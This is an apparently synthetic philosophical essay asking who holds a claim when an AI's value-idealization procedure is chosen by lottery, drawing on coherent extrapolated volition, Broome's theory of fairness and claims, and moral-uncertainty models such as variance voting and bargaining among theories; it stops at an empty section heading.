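# Who has a claim when an AI's value-idealization procedure is chosen by lottery

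## What a lottery among idealization procedures would decide

A value-idealization procedure takes people's present values and works out what they would value under better conditions, such as fuller information or longer reflection. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right values, want a very capable AI to act on the result of such a procedure instead of on what people want today. Several procedures look defensible, and they may give different results. A developer who had to pick one and found no good reason to prefer any of them might choose by lottery.

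The philosopher John Broome holds that a lottery is fair because it gives equal claims equal chances. By his definition, a person has a claim to a good when there is a reason they should have it and that reason is a duty owed to them. When several patients need the same kidney, it is easy to see that the patients have the claims. A lottery among idealization procedures selects a procedure, and people then live with the result, so it is much less obvious who, or what, has a claim. Few philosophers have addressed this question, so most of the relevant arguments come from work on moral uncertainty, democratic theory and the ethics of lotteries.

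### Why act on idealized values

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) uses this case to distinguish Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his volition, which is roughly what he would choose if he knew the facts.

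In other cases, working out a person's volition takes more than supplying a missing fact. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and would be horrified at his own plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, though he grants that this is a longer inference than the one about the boxes.

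Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal to make inferences of this kind for the whole of humanity. The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky lists three things that weaken an extrapolated wish as a guide to action: spread (the extrapolation is unpredictable), muddle (the wishes contradict themselves) and distance (the present person would find the result hard to understand). If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

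Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of CEV that Yudkowsky and others last updated in August 2023, adds an argument from history. In this argument, if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they would have told it to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. People today have no special reason to think they are the first generation with nothing left to learn. The Greeks could instead have specified a way for their values to improve, for example by learning facts and hearing arguments, without having to know where the improvement would lead.

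Nick Bostrom calls this general strategy "indirect normativity", in which designers specify a way of finding the values and leave the AI to find them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV among the early versions of indirect normativity. Michael Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, list other possible targets: whatever the true moral theory endorses, whatever a person of exemplary virtue would advance, and whatever values a fair procedure would select.

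An idealization procedure may not produce a kind result. Dale and Saad think it is far from obvious that human preferences are the right target, since some people are sadists. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that four-fifths of humanity, once their values were extrapolated, would vote to disenfranchise the remaining fifth. He declines to rule this out in advance because programmers who adjust the procedure until they like its output would be imposing their own values.

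### How procedures can differ

The description of CEV leaves much open, including whose values to use. Arbital proposes including everyone now alive, even small children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. It leaves out the dead and other mammals, partly because the idealized living could vote to include them later, and partly because "the people who are still alive" is a simple line on which everyone might agree. A commenter on the entry disputes this, arguing that one could as well weight people by their present influence or count everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of these options stands out enough to rule out the others. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* defends starting from a chosen subset of people, but concedes that all of humankind is the more natural focal point.

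"Full information" can describe more than one condition, because a human mind has to take in facts in some order, and what it learns early affects how it interprets the rest. Someone who studies the wars of religion and then lives in a monastery for a year may end with a different view of faith from someone who did them in the reverse order, even though both now know the same things. Yudkowsky accepts something like this for Fred. If Fred spent years learning enough to specify an AI, he could become a different Fred depending on how those years went, and each of these Freds would probably write a different AI.

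Idealization procedures could also differ in whether people reflect alone or together. Yudkowsky rejects modelling the person you would become "if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell", because people grow by dealing with one another and owe some of their decency to it. He also argues that a collective process can decide to let each individual go a separate way, but individuals whom the AI has idealized separately have no joint means of rewriting the rules under which they interact, so a mistake in those rules would be permanent. A questioner he quotes objects that a collective process can coerce people who never accepted it.

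Procedures can also differ in how they treat a person who contradicts himself. *CEV-inspired models* sketches one rule, which starts from what the person would choose in various situations. Where those choices conflict (he prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X), the rule follows his own stated preferences about how to resolve them.

Finally, reflection has to stop somewhere. Short-distance extrapolation gives a result that the person would readily accept once it was explained. Medium-distance extrapolation gives one that would seem obvious only after long education and argument. Long-distance extrapolation gives one that the person, as they are now, could not understand. Yudkowsky thinks that a human friend should stop at the short distance, because humans extrapolate badly and like to meddle. He would let an AI go further, up to a point. He would let people's medium-distance selves decide whether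 to trust the long-distance results.

### Why the choice among them can look arbitrary

Someone choosing among idealization procedures may have nothing to check them against, unlike a doctor, who can check a doubtful thermometer against a better one. If what is good for people just is what they would value after idealization, then the procedure's result sets the standard, and there is no independent answer against which to judge rival procedures.

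Philosophers who discuss this kind of view have tried to settle the choice of procedure by appealing to people's own attitudes. The developer could ask which procedure people prefer now. But people disagree about this, many are torn, and their present preferences about procedures are as open to error as the other preferences that idealization was supposed to correct. Alternatively, the developer could ask which procedure people would prefer once idealized, but that already requires an idealization procedure. A procedure also gains only weak support from the approval of people who have gone through it, because a person who comes out with new values has every reason to approve of the process that produced them, and the same could be true of someone who had been brainwashed.

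*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a parallel point about constructivism, the family of theories on which moral truths are whatever a suitable process of reasoning would deliver. The philosophers Christine Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas each describe such a process but disagree about what it delivers, and data about human behavior cannot show which of them is right. If moral facts instead exist independently of anyone's reasoning, choosing a procedure means estimating which one tracks those facts best, and a lottery would be a response to ignorance.

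The arbitrariness has limits. Many candidates are bad, such as Yudkowsky's example of a process that models Fred as replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to human aspirations and not human flaws, proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even humanity's extrapolated wishes could not override. The proposal is about what an AI may do, not about lotteries, but a developer could also use the floor to exclude procedures before a draw. The respectable procedures may all reach similar results, in which case a lottery among them would decide very little. Yudkowsky leaves this open. He writes that different satisfactory starting points may converge, or each may settle into an endpoint that is best by its own criterion, and that he could accept the second outcome as long as the resulting world was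 a good one to live in. He acknowledges that the programmers would still be making a choice, since "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

### Three procedures and a hundred people

The case for a lottery is strongest when a few good procedures remain, people care how their results differ, and there is no further reason to choose one over the others.

| Procedure | How it idealizes | Whose views it favors |
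|---|---|---|
| A | Each person reflects alone, with full information | 70 people |
| B | The AI simulates a discussion among the whole group | 20 people |
| C | Each person's values change by small steps, and the person endorses every step | 10 people |

All three procedures start from the same 100 people and combine the reflected values by the same rule, so they differ only in how the reflection works. The AI will act on the result of one of them, and its actions will affect everyone.

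A procedure *favors* a person's views if its result would advance her present values more than the results of the rival procedures would. It can do so even if she gets little of what she wants. Suppose that one of the 70 wants the AI to leave nine-tenths of all land wild, and that procedure A would lead it to leave half, B a third and C a tenth. A favors her views, even though it would leave much less land wild than she wants. This measure is somewhat odd, since idealization starts from the thought that present values may be mistaken. Anyone who relies on this measure has to explain why anyone could owe it to a person to advance her uncorrected values.

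A person can endorse a procedure that doesn't favor her views. She endorses it when she accepts it as a good way to settle what the AI should do, whatever the result. The woman who wants wild land may distrust solitary reflection and think that nobody should change her values except by steps she approves. If so, she endorses C, even though it is the procedure that would give her least. All 100 people could endorse C even if it favored the views of only ten.

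Arbital gives an example of how people can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about its result. Two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and a compromise figure would satisfy neither. But both can agree to an AI that weighs the evidence by sound rules, even though they expect it to reach different answers. According to the entry, such agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer. The Greeks of the earlier argument might have endorsed CEV in good faith, then recoiled when its output showed a future without glorious deaths in combat.

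The example stipulates the numbers in the table, but a real developer would have to estimate them or hold the draw without them. To know that A favors the views of 70 people, someone has to run the procedures or forecast their results, and a developer who has seen the results will be tempted to choose the one she likes.

The lottery is a thought experiment, and no one seems to have proposed it as a plan. The literature on CEV contains some similar ideas. Yudkowsky jokes that he will roll thirteen six-sided dice to set the random seeds of the AI program and then auction the dice online, but those dice would settle a detail within one procedure. Arbital recommends flipping a coin when two people want different juices, only one kind is available, and no kind suits both. That coin decides between the wishes of two identifiable people.

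The closest precedent for such a lottery is a model of bargaining among people with different values, in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if talks fail. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees with Thomas Cederborg that this fallback is dangerous. Suppose that one person in a hundred would, as dictator, create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best world is good. If the best world is worth 1, then even if every other dictator would create it, the draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person, and the one percent can extract enormous concessions by holding out for the draw. A lottery among idealization procedures would have the same problem if one of the procedures led to a catastrophe. In the example, however, A, B and C all lead to worlds that the 100 people could accept, and people are divided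 by how much of what they now value each world contains.

The claims that a draw could treat fairly might belong to the procedures, since each is a serious candidate for guiding the AI and a fair draw gives each its due. They might instead belong to the 100 people, each of whom would be owed some chance that the AI will use the procedure that favors her views. The remaining possibility is that no one has a claim, because the reasons for and against each procedure are not duties owed to anybody, and the lottery merely settles a choice that those reasons leave open.

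## Broome's theory of claims and fair lotteries

When there is not enough of a good for everyone who could receive it, choosing the recipients at random sometimes seems fair. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) began by asking when fairness requires this, and argued that a utilitarian approach could not give an adequate answer. In *Fairness*, Broome (1991) offered a general theory in which fairness is the satisfaction of claims in proportion to their strength.

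Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome thinks an expert who understood fairness would sometimes hold a lottery, and not because she might be ignorant or biased. This seems odd, because an expert who knew all about the candidates could weigh the reasons for each and give the good to whoever had the strongest case, while a lottery ignores everything the expert knows.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney and would benefit from it equally. If giving it to either of them has value u, then under expected utility theory, tossing a coin has value ½u + ½u = u, the same as giving the kidney directly to one of them. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this conflicts with people's feelings about fairness, since they think the coin toss is better. Broome tries to explain what the coin toss adds.

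### Claims and other reasons

One kind of reason for giving a person a good is general benefit. Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, imagines a parent who wins a laptop in a raffle. The son would enjoy playing games on it. The daughter is studying programming and could use it to write a game that her brother would enjoy too. The parent has a reason to give it to the daughter, but only because more good would come of it. We weigh such reasons against each other and choose the option with the greatest total.

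A side constraint works differently. Two people are lost in a desert with one bottle of water, which one of them bought the day before. Because the buyer has a right to the water, the other may not take it, regardless of who is thirstier.

A claim is a duty owed to a particular person, which distinguishes it from a reason of general benefit. Unlike a side constraint, a claim doesn't settle what to do, since two people can each have a claim to the same kidney. The duties behind side constraints are also owed to people, so Broome sets them aside and calls the remaining duties "fairness-claims". Most later writers call these simply "claims".

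Broome mentions needs, rights, desert, contracts and debts of gratitude as possible sources of claims. None of these automatically creates a claim. For example, Piller needs an onion to cook dinner. A neighbor whom Piller has helped in the past may owe Piller one, but hardly anyone else does, even though the need is the same whoever supplies the onion.

Broome argues that a claim is not simply a very weighty reason of general benefit. He imagines a commander who has to send one soldier on a mission that will probably kill whoever goes. The soldiers are alike, except that one has talents that make the mission more likely to succeed but don't improve her chance of survival. If the commander decides by weighing reasons, the talented soldier goes. This doesn't change if each soldier has a claim to stay behind and the commander gives each claim a large weight W. With n soldiers, sending any one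 of them satisfies the claims of the other n − 1, which adds (n − 1)W to the total. Since this amount is the same whoever goes, her talent still decides the matter, however large W is.

Broome thinks it would be unfair to send her without a lottery, since she has as good a claim to stay behind as anyone else. If he is right, claims must do something other than add weight. He accepts that the commander should still send her if the mission is important enough.

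### Satisfying claims and satisfying them proportionally

According to Broome, claims "should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied proportionally." He counts only the second requirement as fairness. The first belongs to the rest of morality, and it allows claims to be added up, so satisfying two is better than satisfying one. Claims can't be added up this way when judging fairness. If a doctor can satisfy either one person's claim or the equal claims of two others, both choices are unfair because both treat equal claims unequally.

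Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate proportional satisfaction with an example about debt. Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio, but he has only 40. He has promised to repay both, so their claims are equally strong, though for different amounts. He should therefore satisfy the same fraction of each claim, by paying 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio.

In another of their cases, the claims are for the same amount but differ in strength. Anna has worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta three, and the project turns out to be worth 20. Each has a claim to the whole 20, but Beta's is three times as strong, so Anna should get 5 and Beta 15. In general, if person i has a claim of strength w_i and receives a fraction s_i of what she has a claim to, the division is fair when s_i / w_i is the same for everyone.

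This condition fixes only how the fractions compare. Romeo would be just as fair if he paid them 5 and 15, or nothing at all. Piller compares fairness to being equally rich, which nobody can determine by looking at only one person's wealth.

Hooker (2005), in a paper titled *Fairness* like Broome's, finds this hard to accept. He imagines promising to pay Jack and Jill £50 each, then burning the money he has with him. He has treated them equally, but he doesn't think he has treated either of them fairly, because neither got what he owed them. On his view, fairness itself requires "the greatest possible proportionate satisfaction of claims."

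Piller defends Broome with a case that seems just as damaging to him. A lecturer marks essays by throwing dice. The students all have the same claim to a proper mark, and all are treated alike. They can complain of injustice and disrespect. But if the lecturer then marks one essay properly and the mark is poor, that student can also complain that everyone else had a chance to do better with the dice. Piller argues that we need a word for such comparative complaints, and Broome uses "fairness". Wintein and Heilmann use the word for both kinds of complaint, distinguishing comparative from absolute fairness.

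Much of this disagreement is about a word, since Broome agrees that people should pay their debts. But the reason for holding a lottery has to come from the comparative requirement. Tossing a coin to decide which of two patients gets a kidney satisfies exactly one claim, and so does giving it to one of them without a toss. The requirement to satisfy as many claims as possible therefore gives no reason to toss the coin.

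### One kidney and two patients

The patients, Karl and Carla (names Wu uses in a similar case), both need the one available kidney and have equal claims to it. The doctor has three options.

| What the doctor does | Karl's and Carla's chances | Result | Equal treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the kidney | 0 and 0 | Neither gets it | Yes, in chances and in result |
| Tosses a coin | ½ and ½ | One of them gets it | In chances only |
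| Gives it to Carla directly | 0 and 1 | Carla gets it | In neither |

Withholding the kidney is perfectly fair, but it would be terrible, because someone would die while a kidney that could have saved them went unused. The doctor should accept some unfairness to prevent this.

The coin toss and the direct gift both provide one transplant, so they do the same amount of good. But unlike the direct gift, the coin toss treats Karl and Carla equally in one respect, by giving them the same chance. The doctor should therefore toss the coin. It is only second best in fairness, because only one patient gets the kidney, but it is the best option overall.

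When the benefit is smaller, withholding it from everyone can be the right choice. Piller describes children who want different family outings on a Sunday. Offered a coin toss, they refuse, because they would rather stay at home than see a sibling win. Broome's theory gives them some support, since staying at home is fairer and losing an outing is much less serious than losing a life. Similarly, two rival states might prefer that nobody got a prestigious project.

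The greater good can also outweigh fairness when a lottery is available, so showing that a lottery is fair is not enough to show that anyone should hold it. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) discusses this conflict in the rationing of medical care. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) would save five people rather than one without tossing a coin, even though he considers the coin toss fair.

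Broome says that a lottery gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", which is an equal chance of getting the good. He adds that this works only if the chance counts as a surrogate satisfaction of the person's claim. Many readers have taken him to mean that the chance is a substitute for the good. On this view, which L. A. Kornhauser and L. G. Sager put forward in 1988, a lottery divides an indivisible good by dividing the probability of getting it. Peter Stone and Tim Henning both deny that chances can stand in for goods in this way, and they criticize Broome as if he thought they could.

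Piller thinks they have misread him. If Karl and Carla shared a cake equally, nothing would be left over, but when the doctor tosses a coin, each gets a 50% chance and then one of them also gets a whole kidney. According to Piller, a lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, not anyone's claim. Giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, whether or not a chance is worth anything in itself.

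A passage from Broome's 1984 paper supports this reading. He writes that a random choice is less than perfectly fair "because the treatment is not perfectly equal", not because some people go without the good. The 1991 passage is harder to reconcile with it, since Broome speaks there of a surrogate satisfaction of the person's claim. Piller accepts that Broome uses the phrase ambiguously.

### Unequal claims and weighted lotteries

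When claims are unequal, Broome holds that a stronger claim requires more satisfaction and a weaker claim still requires some. Money can be divided to match the strengths of the claims, as with Anna and Beta. For an indivisible good, he proposes a weighted lottery, in which each claimant's relative chance of winning should equal the relative strength of her claim, as Sharadin (2016) puts it in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. In Wu's example, Karl would gain nine good years from the kidney and Carla eleven. If the strength of a claim is proportional to the number of years, Karl should have a 9/20 chance and Carla an 11/20 chance.

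Broome has two arguments for giving Karl a chance. First, Karl's fair chance was one half when the claims were exactly equal, so it is hard to believe that it falls to zero if he is very slightly less needy than Carla. Second, if a lottery were right only when claims were exactly equal, even a tiny difference between claims would outweigh the fairness that a lottery brings, and Broome thinks fairness is too important for that.

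Hooker objects with a case in which one claim is far stronger than the other. You need some medicine to save your life, and I need it to save my little finger. If a life is about a thousand times as important as a little finger, a weighted lottery would give me roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine while you die. Hooker sees no unfairness in giving it to you without a lottery. He concludes that fairness can't be the proportional satisfaction of claims. He explains the ordinary coin toss more simply, by saying that equal chances are the best substitute when people have equal claims to a good but can't have equal shares of it. This explanation doesn't support weighted lotteries.

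Piller thinks the example is misleading because the two benefits differ so much that it is hard to tell whether we are responding to fairness or just to the value of a life. In Piller's replacement, two people have finished a task early and one of them can go home. The benefit is the same for both, but one has done more of the work. Fairness of procedure and fairness of result both count here, and a weighted lottery would be a fair procedure that might unfairly send home the person with the weaker claim.

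Suppose the claims are in the ratio 51 to 49. Sending the harder worker home directly would take a 49% chance away from a colleague with almost as good a claim. The lottery carries a 49% risk of an unfair result, but only a slightly unfair one. Piller thinks the lottery is fairer here, and reads Broome as agreeing. If the ratio is instead 90 to 10, sending the harder worker home directly takes only a 10% chance away from the other. The lottery might send home someone who had done a ninth as much, which would be seriously unfair, so Piller would send the harder worker home.

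On this account, Broome can agree with Hooker about the finger, and Broome's own summary of his view recommends lotteries only when claims are "equal or roughly equal". But the theory then no longer determines when claims are too unequal for a lottery, and someone has to judge in each case which unfairness is worse. Some critics also doubt that anyone could measure claims precisely enough to set the odds.

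### Where claims come from and what they are claims to

Piller points out that the theory doesn't fully explain where claims come from. Broome relies on our ordinary understanding, for example, that parents owe their children attention and that teachers owe it to their students to teach them properly. Newey (2022), in *Fairness and close personal relationships*, treats "what generates a claim?" as the question that anyone who accepts the proportional view must answer.

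Wu compares two cases. In one, someone has two lottery tickets to give to charity and gives both to Oxfam and none to another charity, Care. It would be strange for Care to complain of unfairness. In the other, a doctor has one pill and two equally sick patients, and gives the pill to one of them without tossing a coin. The other patient does seem to have a complaint. Both charities could have used a ticket and both patients could have used the pill, so the benefits don't explain the difference. Wu attributes it to doctors having a duty to treat their patients fairly, which donors don't have to charities.

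Wu is unsure whether a commander has such a duty to soldiers, and therefore whether the soldiers in Broome's example have claims. The same doubt could arise about an AI developer, whose relationship to the people affected might be like a doctor's to patients or like a donor's to charities.

The theory also leaves open what people have claims to. In another of Wu's kidney cases, Mary is in her early twenties and Larry is in his late eighties. If sick people have a claim to medical treatment, Mary's and Larry's claims are equal. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, Mary's is much stronger, because Larry has already had one. Piller uses such choices between young and old to show that people who accept all of Broome's theory can still disagree about what is fair. To apply the theory, they would first have to settle the ethical question of what people have claims to.

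Wu raises a similar problem about chances, asking whether the soldiers have a claim to stay behind or only to a chance of staying behind. If a doctor owed each of two patients only an equal chance of treatment, a fair coin toss would fully satisfy both claims. If the doctor owes each of them the treatment itself, the loser still has an unsatisfied claim after the toss.

### Do claims form a class of their own?

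Hooker doubts that there is any distinct class of reasons for the theory to be about. He considers several ways of marking one off.

Broome distinguishes claims from reasons of general benefit by saying that only claims are duties owed to people. Some utilitarians have denied this, including William Godwin, who held that each person has a right to whatever would do the most good in that person's possession. If Godwin is right, reasons of general benefit are also duties owed to people. Like claims, they can be outweighed by other reasons, so nothing separates the two.

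Defining claims instead by how they work, as the reasons that we should satisfy proportionally, would make the theory empty. It would then mean only that we should satisfy proportionally the reasons that we should satisfy proportionally.

The remaining option is to define claims by their content, as reasons that come from need, desert or agreements. This gives the theory a definite meaning, but Hooker thinks it often gives the wrong result. We hope that the most deserving candidate will get a job, and no one suggests dividing the job in proportion to desert. The first company to patent a medicine takes the rewards even if a rival developed it only a few months later. Hooker suspects that needs matter mainly because the neediest people are usually the worst off. But he accepts proportional division in some cases, such as when someone can't pay all his debts in full.

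Piller replies that the theory doesn't need what Hooker is looking for. According to Piller, a single claim creates a requirement to satisfy it, which we can weigh against other considerations, and a requirement to treat it in proportion to other people's claims, which isn't a matter of weighing. Proportionality is therefore not the special way in which one class of reasons works. The principle that equal claims deserve equal treatment can apply to needs, promises and work done, without any of these belonging exclusively to fairness.

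This answers the charge of emptiness, because if a claim is a duty owed to someone, it is a further and substantial thesis that we should satisfy claims proportionally. The reply is less effective against Godwin's view that we owe everyone whatever would benefit them. On that view, every possible beneficiary has a claim, and almost any choice that affects several people becomes a question of fairness. Cases like the onion suggest that Godwin is wrong, since most people don't seem to owe anyone an onion. But they don't give us a test for harder cases, so the theory depends heavily on what "owed" means. Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, goes further and questions whether claims, as Broome understands them, are the right focus for a theory of fairness.

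### When the theory recommends a lottery

Not every lottery is an attempt to be fair. In one of Broome's examples, a person who can't decide between two restaurants tosses a coin. The toss gives each restaurant an equal chance of a customer, just as the doctor's toss gives each patient an equal chance of a kidney. But the diner doesn't owe either restaurant a visit, and tosses the coin only to make a decision, not to be fair to them.

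Broome's theory recommends a lottery only when someone owes a good to at least two parties, their claims are equal or nearly equal, and there is no acceptable way to share it. Hooker, following Nicholas Rescher, points out that people can share many things they can't cut up. They can take turns, sell the thing and split the money, or have one of them buy the other out. A lottery is also inappropriate when there is enough for everyone. Wu imagines a person with £25 who owes £10 to one friend and £15 to another, but wants to keep £5. Tossing a coin to decide which friend to underpay wouldn't make this fair, because the debtor could pay both in full.

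A developer choosing among procedures A, B and C might be in the doctor's position or the diner's. The choice looks indivisible because the AI will act on the result of only one procedure. But to justify the lottery by Broome's theory, the developer would also have to identify what good selecting a procedure provides and to whom she owes it.

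## The view that the procedures themselves have claims

The simplest answer is that procedures A, B and C are the claimants. The developer can use only one of them, and a draw would treat all three equally, as the doctor's coin toss treats Karl and Carla. No philosopher seems to have defended this answer, but philosophers who study moral uncertainty often write about fairness between moral theories, and some of their models give each theory a vote, a piece of property or a lottery ticket. The best case for the answer extends their arguments from theories to procedures.

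The extension from moral theories to idealization procedures is fairly natural. A moral theory ranks the things a person could do, and an idealization procedure, once the developer has run it, ranks the things the AI could do. In both cases, someone has to make a single decision with several conflicting rankings and no good reason to prefer one of them.

### Equity among moral theories

A person is morally uncertain when she knows the relevant facts but not which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that she should often treat this like uncertainty about facts. Each theory gives every option a score for the strength of the reasons for it. She multiplies each score by her confidence in the theory, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

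This works only if the theories' scores share a scale, and often they don't. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by average wellbeing. Matching their scales at either extreme of population size would unfairly favor one of them. If we match the scales so that the same amount is at stake on both views in a world with one inhabitant, the total view's scores in a world of billions are so much larger that they decide almost every question about population size. If we match them in an unimaginably crowded world instead, the average view's scores decide almost everything.

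In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a remedy that he called the principle of equity among moral theories. In any decision, each theory's best option should get the same top score, and each theory's worst option should get the same bottom score. If one theory's scores run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 100, the second theory's scores are divided by 10. Lockhart defended this as "a principle of fair competition among moral theories", and compared it to counting every qualified voter's vote equally, however strongly each voter feels.

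Taken literally, this comparison implies that a rule can be unfair to theories. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that the principle treats theories equally even when much more is at stake according to one than according to another. If theories had claims like those of patients, this would be a serious fault, since a patient who stands to gain more from a kidney may have a stronger claim to it. But Lockhart's model is an election, in which citizens get equal votes however much they have at stake.

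### How variance voting equalizes influence

Lockhart's principle compares theories using only their best and worst options, which can give some theories far too much influence. MacAskill and his co-authors describe Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. The utilitarian scale runs from saving 10 billion lives down to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. On the absolutist theory, every option is either permissible or wrong, with little in between. A murderer comes to Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying. Because the principle treats the worst options on both scales as equally bad, the lie counts as just as bad as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. So Sophie must tell the truth, and would have to even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

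MacAskill and colleagues instead propose variance voting, which gives every theory's scores the same variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. For each theory, we subtract the mean from every score and divide by the standard deviation. We then weight the results by confidence in the theory and add them up as before.

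Suppose someone is equally confident in two theories and has four options.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Total on Lockhart's principle | Theory 1, rescaled | Theory 2, rescaled | Total in variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 18 | 2 | **20** | 1.00 | −0.71 | 0.29 |
| X | 18 | 0 | 18 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Y | 0 | 18 | 18 | −1.00 | 1.57 | **0.57** |
| Z | 0 | 8 | 8 | −1.00 | 0.14 | −0.86 |

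Both theories' scores run from 0 to 18, so Lockhart's principle leaves them unchanged and W wins. But theory 1 gives every option either 0 or 18, with a mean of 9, so its standard deviation is 9. Theory 2 has a mean of 7, and its scores are 5, 7, 11 and 1 away from it. The average of the squares is (25 + 49 + 121 + 1) / 4 = 49, so the standard deviation is 7. After rescaling, the gap between W and Y is 2 on theory 1 and about 2.3 on theory 2, and Y wins. Multiplying all of theory 2's scores by ten would also multiply its mean and standard deviation by ten, so the rescaled scores would stay the same.

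Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, called the arbitrariness of Lockhart's principle perhaps its most telling problem. One could just as well equalize the distance between the best option and the average one, or between the average and the worst. Each rule treats all theories alike in some respect, but the rules give different answers. The economist Amartya Sen made the same complaint about a similar rule for comparing people's utilities.

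MacAskill and colleagues agree that Lockhart gave no good reason for choosing the range. But they reply that we can make a principled choice if we start from equal say, the idea that a theory's influence should depend only on the decision-maker's confidence in it. They offer two ways to make this idea precise.

One way to measure a theory's say is by how far it is from having no influence. A theory that gives every option the same score never affects a decision. If there are two options, we can plot each theory as a point, with one option's score on each axis, and the theories that score both options equally lie on a diagonal line. A theory's say is its distance from that line. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, however many options there are, so giving theories equal say means giving them equal variance.

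The other argument adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election. Suppose we have no idea how the decision-maker's confidence will be divided among the possible theories, and her confidence in one of them then rises very slightly. Her decision should improve a little, in expectation, by that theory's standard. Theories have equal say only if this improvement is the same size whichever theory she became more confident in, and only variance voting achieves this.

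These arguments answer Sepielli's charge for anyone who already accepts equal say. But the variance also depends on how finely we divide the options, so the rule needs a further decision about how much each option counts. The arguments also do not show that anyone owes a theory equal say, and MacAskill and colleagues accept Sepielli's point that "one cannot be unfair to a theory." Their reason for equal say is that a person who doesn't know which theory is right should not let an arbitrary choice of units settle the matter.

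### Voting budgets, property and lottery tickets

Other models come closer to treating theories as claimants. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained AI agents in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems, in which an agent can save several people by harming one. They wanted each moral theory to influence the agent in proportion to the designer's credence (degree of belief) in it, which they called "proportional say". By their definition, every theory has the same voting budget and uses it up on the same terms, and its votes are then weighted by its credence. They suggest thinking of the credence as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favors the theory.

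In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's methods, a sub-agent for each theory uses a budget to vote for and against actions. The sub-agents learn to vote tactically. A sub-agent that only slightly prefers its first choice to a good compromise may still put its whole budget on the first choice, so an action that is no theory's favorite can never win. Ecoffet and Lehman also adapted variance voting, which avoids this by using the scores directly instead of letting the sub-agents choose how to vote.

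Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use a market instead of an election. They imagine Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that recommends deworming pills for children in distant countries and one that recommends local soup kitchens. Each theory has a representative, who owns a share of Jane's money equal to her credence in the theory and can spend it as the theory recommends. If Jane's credences are 60% and 40%, she ends up dividing her money 60 to 40.

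The representatives can also make deals. In another case, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the two gifts would cancel out. Kaczmarek and his co-authors value this outcome at 0 on both theories and giving all the money to a malaria charity at 3 on both, so the representatives agree to fund the charity. The model uses the Nash bargaining solution to choose among possible deals, which means maximizing the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal.

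When a decision leaves nothing to divide, one version of the model holds a lottery among the representatives, giving each a chance of deciding equal to the credence in its theory. The lottery is used only if they can't agree on an option first. Suppose 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and a rescuer can fully protect only one shaft from a flood. She gives equal credence to two theories, one on which all the animals count the same and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. An even draw between the shafts is worth (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 on the first theory and (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 on the second. Protecting neither shaft would save some of each species, and both theories value this more than the draw, so the representatives agree on it.

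This is close to a lottery among idealization procedures. Procedures A, B and C would each have a representative with a ticket, and if the representatives found no compromise, the winner would decide what the AI does. The model's language is that of entitlement: each representative gets her "fair share of property rights" over the decision-maker's resources. Lloyd's earlier working paper, *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, also gives each one a "fair chance to win the lottery". Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament whose delegates represent "the interests of each moral theory", and suggest that each option should have a chance of winning equal to its share of the delegates' votes.

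A defender of the procedures' claims could take all this literally. The scarce good would be influence over the AI. The better supported a procedure is, the stronger its claim would be, and a lottery ticket would give that claim what Broome calls a surrogate satisfaction. Equally well-supported procedures would have equal claims, so the developer would treat one of them unfairly if she simply picked another.

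### Neutrality and the equal treatment of options

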